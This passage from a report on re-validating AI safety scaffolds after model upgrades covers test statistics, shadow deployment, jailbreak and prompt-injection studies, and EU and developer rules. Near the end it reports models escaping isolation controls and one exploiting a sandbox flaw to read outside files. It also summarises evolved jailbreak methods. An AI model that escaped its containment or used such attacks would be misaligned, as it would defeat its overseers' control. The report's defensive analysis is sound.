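Even a scaffold that passes every test can fail in use. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). With 300 tests, the limit is about 1%, so a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day could still fail about ten times a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the deployer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

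The tests have to be independent. Sixty prompts run five times each don't count as 300 tests, and neither do 300 rewordings of one jailbreak. The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests the system will receive. Attackers look for prompts that work, so a low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how the system will do against someone who can keep trying.

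### How often outcomes change

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

Each outcome is a category, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The deployer estimates D as the share of test prompts whose outcome changed. If the outcomes are "pass" and "fail", D in the worked example is 28/1,000, or 2.8%, although the average moved by only 1.2 points.

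D doesn't show whether a change was for the better, and it misses changes within a category. If the pharmacy's chatbot used to give the right dose and now gives a wrong one, D stays the same because the chatbot answered both times. Abbas and colleagues therefore also check whether each answer is correct. A system that varies from run to run has a D above zero even when compared with itself, so the deployer should compare D with the figure from running the old system twice.

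### Running the new version in parallel

Test prompts never match real traffic exactly, so before release a deployer can run the new version in what is often called shadow mode. The old system keeps answering customers while the new one processes copies of their messages, and nobody acts on the new system's answers. Uber runs new policies for its filter this way on a sample of traffic. A policy that does well then makes real decisions in a limited rollout. If it causes a regression, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old policy.

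Pal and colleagues warn against treating disagreements between the two versions as errors. The new version may be right, and the two will also agree when both miss the same attack. At Uber, a stronger model judges messages without access to the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar routine for the guardrails Cisco sells. Cisco never overwrites a released version, so several can run side by side and customers can return to an earlier one. Checking a new detection model takes days to weeks. Before release, the team looks at changes in the false-positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all messages flagged. Both accounts come from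 the companies, and neither reports how many bad updates they have stopped by running versions in parallel.

The main cost is paying for two systems. At Claude Fable 5's launch price, copying 100,000 messages of 2,000 tokens each to the new version every day would cost $2,000 a day for input alone. A 5% sample would cost $100 a day, but a failure that affects one message in 100,000 would appear in it only about once every 20 days. People would also have to review the sample's disagreements, which would total 140 a day at a D of 2.8%. Cisco saves some computing by storing the scores of components that haven't changed.

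Parallel running works less well for long conversations. Customers reply to the old system's answers, so the deployer can't learn how they would have responded to the new version's answers. With agents, the deployer also has to block or simulate the new version's actions, or a customer's payment could go out twice.

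## Whether safety evidence for one model counts for the next

Deployers who skip these tests usually reason that because the scaffold kept the old model safe and the new model is better, the scaffold will keep the new model at least as safe. A bank might reason this way if its chatbot passed safety tests last year and the replacement model beats the old one on every published benchmark.

A system's safety score is the model's own score plus the scaffold's uplift. Maths and coding benchmarks measure neither, so a model that is "better" on them may not make the system safer. The argument needs four further premises, which deployers rarely state.

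### The hidden premises

One premise is that the interface hasn't changed, so the new model accepts the same requests and returns answers the bank's software can read. This is the easiest premise to check. The bank can read the provider's migration notes and send a few hundred messages through the whole system.

The old evidence also applies only if the new model responds to the bank's instructions as the old one did. Uplift has varied too much between models for the bank to assume this, so the bank has to measure both uplift and refusals of harmless requests on the new model.

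The new model's default safety must be no worse than the old model's, at least for the requests that the bank receives. The provider's published tests help show this if they cover similar requests, but running the new model without the scaffold is a more direct check.

Finally, the threats must be the same. A more capable model can do more for an attacker, and the bank may have upgraded so that the chatbot could handle payments as well as questions. To justify this premise, the bank needs a new list of what could go wrong and attacks developed against the new model.

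### Whether newer models are safer by default

Some of the strongest evidence for steady improvement comes from OpenAI's work on prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and a group of defending models for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. It then trained GPT-5.6 on injections that GPT-Red wrote. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more resistant still.

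GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% measures how well it resists an attacker it trained against. The Decoder points out that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

In an earlier OpenAI upgrade, GPT-5.4 resisted injections through email better than its predecessor but did slightly worse on injections through function calls, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Both tests used attacks from the same data as the model's training, so they could not show how it would handle new attacks.

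Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. A program started from 400 harmful requests and evolved attacks against each model by varying the request, the strategy (such as role play or a claim of authority) and the encoding. It kept the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. An attack counted as successful if a small judge model classified the answer as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran this process three times per model and sent each model the original requests once. The last two columns show results for evolved attacks.

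| Model | Evolved attacks that succeeded | Original requests that succeeded | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but each model had only three runs. When two models are compared, their six results can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely, so chance alone would produce this 10% of the time. The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported statistically significant differences, but Mitra withdrew those claims in November after finding an error in the software that calculated them.

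On this point, the original requests are better evidence than the evolved attacks. About 45 of the 400 requests succeeded against Gemma 3 and 21 against Gemma 2, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, but a larger judge model agreed with only 34 of 46 "harmful" verdicts in a sample.

The study doesn't establish what caused the setback. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest overall. Each generation was also larger than the last, and Mitra did not test any scaffold. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that each new model is safer than the last. Even Gemma 4 did much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation, so a deployer worried mainly about that would have been better off staying with Gemma 2.

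Testing Gemma 3 with old attacks would have missed most of its vulnerability, as it did with Gemini 2.5. Attacks evolved against other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show a similar setback in a much stronger model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, both with no system prompt and with the one in Anthropic's chat product. It also gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused with that prompt.

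| Model | Safe, no system prompt | Safe, with prompt | Harmless requests refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Without a prompt, unsafe answers rose from 3.06% on Fable 5 to 5.33% on Fable 5.1. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 2.6 points on Fable 5 and 4.9 points on Fable 5.1, which left the two models practically equal. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 also refused fewer harmless requests. However, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a near-final version of the prompt for that model's launch, so the result doesn't show how well an unchanged prompt would have done.

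Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it withheld an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of these answers discouraged drug use. But a pharmacy's prompt that only forbids stating doses might not prevent such answers. Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result to date on an outside test of prompt injection, so whether it was safer than its predecessors depends on which danger is meant.

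Developers also fix such faults in their own scaffolds. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its chat product. A company that uses the model through the API supplies its own system prompt, so it would have to find and correct the fault itself.

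A newer model can refuse more harmful requests and still pose a greater risk, because each failure can do more harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, or to about a fifth of its previous level. If a successful attack on Astra did ten times as much damage as one on Sol, the expected harm per request would still roughly double.

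### Limits enforced in code

Some controls barely depend on how a model reads text. Suppose the model can request transfers, but the bank's payment software, which is ordinary code, rejects any transfer above £500 unless the customer has confirmed it in the bank's app. The code treats a request the same way whether the old or the new model sent it. Tests of that limit remain valid after a model upgrade, provided the code hasn't changed and every payment has to pass through it.

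An instruction to ask for confirmation is different, even if it describes the same limit. OpenAI used to train one fixed confirmation policy into its models for computer use, but with GPT-5.4 it began training the model to follow a policy written in its instructions. OpenAI can now correct the policy quickly and developers can adjust it, but the result again depends on how the model interprets the text. A bank that wants to guarantee confirmation needs the payment software to require it.

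Code can enforce only what the bank can define exactly. The £500 limit does not stop the model from sending £400 to a fraudster, or from making ten such payments unless the code also limits the daily total. An amount or an account number also cannot show whether the model misled the customer into agreeing. Many harms involve no tool at all. If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a user how many tablets would be fatal, a payment limit is irrelevant, and a filter for such answers has the same difficulties as any other filter.

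A fixed limit can also make the system less useful after an upgrade. If the new model attempts transfers above the limit more often, the code will block them all, but more customers' tasks will go unfinished.

A stronger model may also find a way around the code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. An outside testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. These were unusual settings, but an older model's failure to escape is poor evidence that the containment has no flaws.

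The bank should therefore ensure that the model cannot access passwords or unrestricted tools, and retest the boundaries when a model becomes better at finding software flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered approach that combines sandboxes with alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model developers to meet duties under the AI Act. Its safety rules, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deal with "systemic" risks: large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation, loss of human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Its chairs drafted it assuming it would cover about 5 to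 15 companies.

A developer that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a new model on the market. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so the Code allows some evidence to carry over. It also makes further allowances for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

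- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in safety measures, that could materially raise the risk.

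The second condition excludes most real upgrades. A cheaper, slightly weaker version of a tested model might qualify, but a new flagship model with much higher scores would not. The bank takes higher capability as a reason to trust old evidence, but under the Code it is a reason to gather new evidence.

The developer of a model that qualifies can skip evaluation by outside experts and the six-monthly update of the model's report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. The scheme's weakness is that any model on sale before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

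Developers must also update their reports when something materially undermines the case that a model is acceptably safe. The Code's examples include changed abilities, access to more tools, and changes in how other software uses the model. If the developer caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The tests must examine how well safety measures work under attack and how likely that is to change.

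None of this requires the bank to test its scaffold, because the chapter applies to the developers of models, not to AI systems built on them. Developers must consider the software they can reasonably foresee around a model, and test with scaffolds and tools similar to those they expect people to use. But they can't test every customer's safety prompt, and a chatbot that reveals an account balance would not be a systemic risk anyway.

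The Code does help the bank get information. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the Code's transparency chapter promise to keep current documentation for every model and share information with companies that build on it. According to the law firm Freshfields, such a company can request more if it explains why it needs the information to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. Before an upgrade, the bank could ask what the developer knows about changes in refusals.

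### What developers require of themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to testing its models regularly against set risk thresholds. With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card that explains whether the new model changes its overall view of the risks. Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, if it judges that the new model does not advance the frontier and that the result is unlikely to change the assessment.

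OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. When a new model stays at the same level as an earlier one, OpenAI may reuse its approach. For GPT-5.4, it applied the biological safeguards it had described for GPT-5 and built on the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.3 Codex. For GPT-5.6, it adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these rules may change.

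Both frameworks concern severe harms from the developer's own models and don't certify a customer's scaffold. The published safety tests don't assess the customer's scaffold either. Anthropic's tests of harmful requests cover the model without a system prompt and Anthropic's own chat product, but not the bank's chatbot.

### Staying on the tested model

A deployer can put off the question by keeping the old model, but a hosted model is available only until the provider retires it. Suppose the provider gives the bank 90 days' notice. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The bank's tests may be simpler, but if each round took that long and the bank started at once, two rounds with a repair between them would take about eight of the 13 weeks.

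After the old model is retired, the bank also can't switch back to it, which would be the easiest fix if customers report problems with the new one. It can compare the new model only with answers it saved from the old one. If the old model was also the fallback for refused requests, the bank has to replace the fallback and test the replacement too.

The bank can keep the tested version of an open model on its own machines for as long as it likes, but safety evidence can become outdated even if the model never changes. While developing GPT-Red, OpenAI discovered a new kind of injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" that could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1. It now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a separate set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A deployer who stayed on GPT-5.1 because human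 testers had found little wrong would have greatly underestimated how easy it was to break.

### Full re-validation or lighter checks

The strictest policy is to treat every upgrade as a new system and repeat all the tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers some support for this, although it is about training new models. OpenAI wants to build safety cases for AI, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But it says that complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous as those industries. If new abilities bring new behaviour, tests on the previous model could not have covered it.

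Full re-validation is expensive, though, and can make a system less safe if it delays an upgrade that fixes known weaknesses. A bank that needs six months to run every test would spend those months using a model that attackers already know how to break. Full re-validation may also waste effort on differences that don't matter. If a provider releases a faster version of the same model with the same training and interface, the bank may learn very little from repeating every expert attack.

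As one check before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the model write the final answer in anonymised conversations representative of recent GPT-5.2 traffic, then used software to label unsafe or deceptive answers. This is much cheaper than paying experts to look for new attacks. OpenAI treats it mainly as a check for large regressions, and it tests the model without the other safety layers. A bank could run the same check with its whole scaffold in place, although old conversations won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

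The case for lighter checks depends on showing that two models are alike, which is easier for a developer than for a deployer. Under the EU Code, a developer can use a reference model only if it knows enough about that model's design, abilities, tendencies and safety measures. A bank renting a hosted model knows little of this and has to judge by version numbers and the provider's advice, neither of which is reliable enough. Anthropic told developers that their Fable 5 prompts should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes, yet without a prompt, the new model's unsafe answers had risen by three quarters. In Shire and Kim's tests, the small version change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than doubled a detector's false alarms.

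A deployer therefore has to rely mostly on testing both models to judge whether they are alike. A short test on the bank's own cases can justify skipping a longer one if the two models' results match closely and the new model has no important new abilities or tools. A short test justifies little when a single rare failure would be disastrous.

The bank could also adopt the EU Code's requirement that developers state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case that a model's risks are acceptable. When the bank approves its chatbot, it could record that the approval lapses if the model version changes, if the chatbot gains a new tool, or if more than one verdict in 1,000 becomes unreadable. An engineer who later switches the model would know that last year's test results no longer count as approval.
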